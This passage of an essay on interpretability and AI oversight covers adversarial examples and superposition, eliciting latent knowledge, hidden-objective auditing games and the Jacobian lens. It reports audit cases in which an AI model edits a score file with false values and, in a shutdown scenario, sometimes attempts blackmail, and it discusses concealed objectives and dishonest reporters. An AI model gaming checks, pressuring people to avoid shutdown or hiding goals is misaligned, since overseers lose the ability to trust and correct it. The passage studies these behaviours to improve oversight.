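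This is probably the best evidence in any of the four cases for content that people lack. The patterns apply to new images, and networks use them. But a pattern that people can't see need not involve a concept that they can't understand. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that are invisible to us, but a botanist with the right camera can easily describe them. If the non-robust features turned out to be particular fine textures, they would be familiar or definable. If people could learn to sort magnified examples without finding a definition, the features would be teachable. The experiment shows that the patterns predict the label, but not what the patterns are.

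The rival explanation is superposition, which requires no hidden patterns. It can make a network register something that is absent, as when a contract in French produced a faint reading for "recipe" in the pentagon of five subjects. An adversarial example could be a much larger version of that error.

As with the limits on storage in superposition, interference is much worse when all the errors have the same sign. Suppose that a change to a picture raises 200 unrelated features by 0.2 each in a layer of 4,096 neurons. If their overlaps with the "truck" direction have random signs, the reading for "truck" moves by about 0.04. If all 200 overlaps have the same sign, it moves by about 0.6. Ordinary pictures hardly ever produce such an alignment, but someone could alter a picture deliberately to create one. Every feature could be ordinary, such as "fur" or "wheel", and none would have changed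 by much.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found the pattern this explanation predicts. They compared an ordinary network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist such alterations. In the ordinary network, unaltered inputs activated a few features that interfered little with each other, while adversarial inputs activated many interfering features at once. In the adversarially trained network, both kinds of input activated only a few features. The average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects vulnerability with superposition, using toy models and public datasets.

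This comparison shows that interference and vulnerability are correlated, but not that interference is the only cause of vulnerability. Adversarial training might reduce interference by rearranging the directions of the same features. It might also make the network drop some features, leaving more room for the rest and reducing interference as a side effect. If the dropped features were the non-robust ones, Ilyas and colleagues would be right too.

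Elimadi argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition. The test used artificial data whose features were already divided into robust and non-robust ones. The features that the network dropped after adversarial training matched the non-robust set exactly. They had also interfered more, on average, than the features it kept. Most of the features it kept lay in nearly opposite pairs, the arrangement that interferes least.

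A toy model with known features is a good way to test this chain of events. Elimadi's model shows that both explanations can be true of one network, so evidence of interference does not refute the claim about hidden patterns. But Elimadi chose in advance which features were non-robust, so the result can't show that photographs contain such features, or how much of a real network's vulnerability they cause.

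The toy model also can't help place adversarial examples in the grid, because each of its features is just one number in a list, so the question of whether a person could see or describe it doesn't arise. If interference between ordinary features explains most adversarial examples, the content is familiar and only the encoding is strange. If non-robust features explain most of them, some of the content may be alien, but to find out, researchers would have to isolate those features in a real network and test whether people can define them or learn to recognise them.

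## Which kind of unfamiliarity threatens oversight

An engineer can try to protect an image classifier from adversarial examples without knowing whether interference or hidden patterns cause them. People who oversee an AI system check what it represents so that they can correct it. They can't ignore the cause as easily, because it determines whether a better decoder would be enough.

### Finding, understanding and judging

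Suppose an AI system keeps a company's accounts, and an overseer suspects that the system has made a mistake and is leaving it out of its reports. The overseer first has to find the variable in the network that tracks the mistake. Then they have to understand the variable, for example by establishing that it means "this total is wrong" and not "this total is unusual". Finally, they have to judge whether the system is using the variable acceptably, which depends on whether the mistake is a rounding error or a large missing sum. The grid of encoding and content predicts which of these steps will fail.

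| | Finding the variable | Understanding it | Judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar content, familiar encoding** | Easy | A label is enough | Depends on the facts of the case |
| **Familiar content, unfamiliar encoding** | Fails until someone decodes the mixture | Easy after decoding | Depends on the facts of the case |
| **Alien content, familiar encoding** | Possible, by changing neurons and watching the output | Fails | Fails, except through its effects |
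| **Alien content, unfamiliar encoding** | Fails until someone decodes the mixture | Fails even after decoding | Fails, except through its effects |

Familiar content can also be hard to judge. Templeton and colleagues found dictionary entries in Claude 3 Sonnet for lying and power-seeking, but warn against reading too much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. An entry for deception might be active only because the model is summarising a spy novel. The overseer would have to find out how the model is using the entry, but would know what to ask.

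An overseer can't search for a concept they don't have. But if an alien concept has its own neuron, they can find that neuron by changing neurons one at a time and seeing which ones affect the reports. They would then have a set of cases that activate it, but wouldn't know what those cases have in common.

### The case that encoding is the lesser threat

A familiar concept in an unfamiliar encoding is still present in the activations, so a better decoder can find it, and overseers will understand it once they find it. The search is also much easier because they know what to look for. They can collect examples of the concept and train a probe on them without first decoding the rest of the network.

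This can work even when a model's answers are false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the models' activations, especially in the middle layers, usually still recovered the correct answer. This was a fairly easy case because the researchers had planted the errors themselves and knew the right answers.

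Simple probes have also done well on a more practical task. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that they detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate method. The result counted against autoencoders, but it supports the argument that familiar content is findable, because harmful intent is a concept that people have and can label, and one of the simplest methods could detect it.

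The obvious objection is that an overseer who looks for deceit and doesn't find it has learned little, because dictionaries are incomplete. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model represents an intention to deceive its user. Suppose also that such an intention would have a 60 percent chance of showing up in the dictionary, about the same as a London borough had in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. If nothing shows up, the probability falls to

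0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4 percent

If the intention is rare in the training text and has only a 10 percent chance of having an entry, the same search lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 9. Both figures hold only if the search never gives a false alarm.

An overseer could train a probe for deceit instead, but this requires correctly labeled examples of deceit. Researchers can create examples by instructing a model to lie, but a probe trained on these staged lies may detect that the model is following an instruction to play a part rather than deceit. The lies that matter most have no labels because nobody has noticed them.

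People who think that encoding is the lesser threat can reasonably reply that their claim is about the long run, when decoders will be better than today's poor ones. But an overseer who has to approve a system this year can use only this year's tools, and these would miss a familiar intention that only a future decoder could reveal, just as they would miss an alien one.

### An auditing game

A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues tested whether people can find something that a model has been trained to hide. Their language model had learned that reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate. Its concealed objective was to write responses that suited those biases. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026),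 which extends the approach to a wider range of hidden behaviours.

The game shows that hidden content can be discovered when the content is familiar. The objective was strange, but it was easy to state and judge, so the teams had no trouble understanding it once they found it. Researchers can implant only objectives that they can describe, so an auditing game of this kind can't measure how well people would cope with an alien concept.

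The game also makes oversight look easier than it is. The players knew that someone had implanted a behaviour, whereas the overseer of an ordinary system doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Unlike a team that fails in the game, an overseer who fails doesn't learn that they missed something.

### The case that alien content is the greater threat

Suppose researchers have completely decoded a system that controls a power grid and found a variable, q, that rises before the system reroutes electricity. They can predict and change q, and they can show that it groups cases consistently. But no description fits those cases, and engineers who study them don't learn to recognise them. The overseers are in the position Yudkowsky predicted, because they can read every variable but still can't tell whether the system has good reasons for rerouting power.

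One objection is that overseers don't need to understand q if they can learn how a high q affects the things they care about, such as whether hospitals lose power, whether equipment fails and what it all costs. They have concepts for those things. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do.

This is a good objection where people can observe the consequences soon enough to act on them, but it is weaker where they have to rely on the system to predict the consequences. They would then need a way to get the prediction in human terms and to know that the answer is honest.

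### The diamond in the vault

The best-known treatment of this difficulty is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some plans might involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine on the recording when it isn't. The predictor may contain information about the tampering, but the predicted recording won't show it.

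The standard example, which also appears in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is a diamond in a vault. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will be there in an hour or will only appear to be, perhaps because a thief has altered the camera feed or left a fake. So developers train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions about the vault by reading the predictor's activations.

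The reporter can do well in training in two ways. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) defines a direct translator as a reporter that answers faithfully according to what the model represents, and a human simulator as one that answers as a human judge would, inferring from limited evidence. To see why training may not separate them, let a be 1 if the camera shows the diamond and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the predictor represents both, and the reporter computes w_a a + w_b b, where an output of 1 means "yes, the diamond is in the vault" and 0 means "no".

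| Case | Camera (a) | Vault (b) | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in view of the camera | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Theft with an altered feed | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |

The two cases that a human can check, the quiet night and the visible theft, require only that w_a and w_b add up to 1. The direct translator has weights (0, 1) and the human simulator has weights (1, 0), so both fit perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's account for lay readers compares the outcome of such training to a coin flip. The altered feed would distinguish them, but a human who sees only the camera would label that case "yes". If developers included it with that label, only the weights (1, 0) would fit, and training would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly.

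Developers could stage a theft with an altered feed and label it correctly, since they would know what had happened. In the example, that one case forces the weights to be (0, 1). *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a general condition for this to work. It assumes that a linear map, an "ontology translation", turns the model's features into the human's. Under that assumption, the ambiguity disappears if the cases the human understands correctly are varied enough to cover the space of feature strengths.

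But real predictors have far more than two variables, and developers can stage only the tricks they think of. After training on altered feeds, a reporter's answers might match what a human with access to the camera's logs would believe, and still be wrong about a convincing fake diamond. Each kind of staged test rules out a reporter that simulates a poorly informed human, but not one that simulates a better informed human who could still be fooled.

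Attempts to make training favour the translator have run into similar trouble. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator sometimes answers "no" where the simulator always answers "yes". A dishonest reporter could pass this test by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick a situation consistent with the recording, then describing that situation. Its answers would vary without depending on whether the diamond was there.

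The example involves only a familiar concept, whether the diamond is in the vault, and b represents it directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) confirms that the problem can arise without alien concepts. It assumes that the developers and the AI agree on what the variables are, and shows that sufficiently capable and well-informed systems are honest exactly when their answers are true, so correct evaluations reward honesty. But it also proves that a training strategy can't guarantee an honest system if it doesn't favour any one robustly capable system over another, even if every evaluation during training is correct.

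Alien content makes the problem worse, because the translator has more to do. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It relates this to ontology identification, the problem of finding what in a system's model corresponds to things in ours. Suppose the predictor has no variable b, and tracks the vault through thousands of quantities that don't single out the diamond. The direct translator then has to work out from them whether the diamond is there. The theorem by Wentworth and Lorell gives some hope that a suitable function exists, but doesn't provide a way to find it. If a function that imitates a human watching the recording is simpler to learn, training may well produce that one instead.

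The reply to the objection about consequences therefore partly succeeds. Overseers can often ignore what a variable means if they can check its effects for themselves, but if they have to ask the system about the effects, they need a translation that they can't fully test. The same is true of familiar concepts, although with those there is at least something specific to find in the activations. Christiano argues that eliciting a model's knowledge only in the easier cases, where there is little doubt about what it knows or how to describe it to a human, would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely, according to the talk abstract in Gerlach's event listing *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

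### Reading activations as words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a tool that finds familiar concepts in activations without labelled examples. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words. The experiment described earlier, in which a small component of a concept's activation pattern had most of the effect on the model's answers, comes from the same paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

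The researchers built it as follows.

1. They considered a very small change to the activation at one layer and one position in a text, and calculated how much it would change the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. They averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand prompts to get a single table, J, for each layer.
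3. To read an activation h, they multiplied it by J and then applied the network's own last step, a table W that turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

scores = W · norm(J h)

Here norm is a rescaling that the network also applies. Apart from this rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of h with one row of WJ, so the lens works like a large set of linear probes, one per token, none of them trained on examples. An activation can lead to a word in one sentence for reasons specific to that sentence, so the lens averages over many contexts to find the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

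Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle of the network contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model from the auditing game, reading its activations at the start of each response. "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words, even for prompts that had nothing to do with the hidden objective, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for any prompt in a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens, an older method that applies W to the activation without first multiplying by J, found neither word in the misaligned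 model.

In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The readouts contained "realistic" when the model was deciding to make the edit and "manipulation" while it was typing the false values. In a third audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an assistant with access to a company's email and read that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The readouts included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, and in 71 percent of them its written reasoning mentioned that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake" and "fictional", mentions of a test fell to 3 percent of trials, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

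Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) assess the work at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commentator is Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind and was first author of the studies of Othello-GPT and modular addition. Nanda is impressed by the readouts but cautious about the blackmail experiment, because removing those directions may simply have stopped the model from writing words like "fake", and what a model writes while reasoning affects what it does next. He is also very impressed that "reward" and "bias" turned up in the auditing-game model, but he notes that such narrow training tends to make a model represent its training topic all the time, so a hidden objective that arose naturally might be less conspicuous.

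### What the lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues found that the readable part of an activation, which a few word directions can reconstruct, never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article that reproduces the spider example on a small Google model, warns against treating variance as a measure of information. The same caution applied to dictionaries. According to Anthropic, when the researchers removed the most active contents of the readable part throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

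The contents of the other 90 percent are less clear. Gurnee and colleagues compared the word directions with a sparse autoencoder's entries and found that most entries point in other directions. Those entries mainly concern grammar and low-level bookkeeping, which is mildly reassuring because an overseer rarely needs to monitor such things. But the comparison covers only features that the autoencoder found and someone could label, so it provides little evidence about any alien concepts in the remainder.

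The lens can also miss familiar facts. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model was evidently also using information about the language that the edit had not changed. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour could likewise become so well practised that it bypasses the readable part, and they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

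In independent tests, Nanda's team reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. The team's poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because it made errors or because the model is weaker. Nanda expects the lens to be good for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measured how well the lens could predict, from activations at the start of a model's turn, whether the model would later produce a particular marker. It used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's way of scoring the readouts gave a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts. A longer word list gave 0.717, although one of the four sets stayed close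 to chance. An overseer who uses the lens therefore still has to guess which words to look for, and the results depend heavily on that guess.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) offers one reason for the misses. It finds that the lens naturally favours tokens the model is about to produce, and that averaging over all positions adds noise from unimportant ones. Using only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the strongest effects significantly improved the results. If this is right, the standard lens may be worst at detecting plans that affect the output only much later, which an overseer would particularly want to know about.

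### An alien concept in a human vocabulary

The lens can only return words, so it could mislead an overseer when applied to a concept that no word expresses. In the earlier entropy example, suppose that a model has a direction for entropy but that "entropy" is not a single token in its vocabulary. The direction would make the model somewhat more likely to output "heat", "mix" and "disorder", so those words might top the list. Each is relevant, but an overseer would probably conclude that the model was representing several familiar concepts when it was representing one quantity.

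An alien concept could also have small effects on many words, so that no word direction stands out and the top of the list is noise or whatever else is active. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts make no sense to them. They don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts with no single-token name, or real content they are failing to recognise. These explanations have very different implications for oversight, and the word list alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

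Preliminary results from Nanda's team suggest that an ordinary concept can be readable in one vocabulary and unreadable in another. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some for whole phrases, such as 是什么意思, "what does it mean". Such tokens appeared in the lens's readouts when a sentence was ambiguous, for instance in crossword clues, puns and lines of poetry. The team then weakened these tokens' directions in the model while it answered the message "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". Normally the model recognised the pun, but in a typical weakened run it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent the same concept, but that the lens can't show it because no single English token expresses it. He hasn't ruled out other explanations.

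Longer descriptions would help with concepts that can be defined. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to derive directions for phrases. They also mention tools that describe activations in free text, but these require more resources and are more likely to produce invented details. Neither approach would help much with concepts that people can learn only from examples, which may include some of AlphaZero's chess plans. Adding a new word to the vocabulary, as Hewitt and colleagues did, would provide a label for such a concept, but the overseer would still have to learn what the label meant.

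The method can only return sensible words, so a list of them is poor evidence that a model's concepts are mostly human ones. The experiments that removed the readable part are better evidence. They indicate that Claude's multi-step reasoning depends heavily on concepts that are at least close to words, which supports the view that encoding is the more common obstacle in current language models. But these models learned from human text and produce it, and Nanda warns that models trained extensively to reason in activations instead of in text may drift away from directions that correspond to human language, and tools of this kind might then stop working.

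### What each misdiagnosis costs

An overseer who mistakes an unfamiliar encoding for alien content gives up too early. In the accounting example, they might decide that the network is beyond human understanding and check only its reports, which leave out the mistake that a probe might have found. They might also withdraw a harmless system because its neurons looked bizarre. Othello-GPT shows how easily this confusion could happen, since its apparent strangeness came from the researchers' own labels.

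An overseer who mistakes alien content for an unfamiliar encoding keeps improving the decoder and accepts the closest available label. Suppose they label a variable "unusual transaction" because it was active on unusual transactions in every test. If the variable tracks something else that coincided with them in the tests, the system may let through a payment that the overseer would have stopped. A better decoder wouldn't have prevented this, because the existing one had already found the right direction.

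Giving up too early is easier to correct than accepting a bad label. One successful decoding shows that the content was familiar after all, and other researchers can try after the overseer stops. No single result exposes a bad label in the same way. When the label fails on a new case, the overseer can blame noise or add an exception, as the researcher who had never heard of entropy did, and the label will still seem correct.

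An overseer has reason to test a variable's label on cases chosen to break it, and to count the exceptions instead of explaining them away. If a variable strongly affects a system's decisions and every label tried for it fails, the overseer can't tell whether the concept is alien or the right description is hard to find. They can still limit the system to decisions whose results people can check for themselves. For example, a bank might let an accounting system propose payments but not make them until someone can say what the variable tracks.
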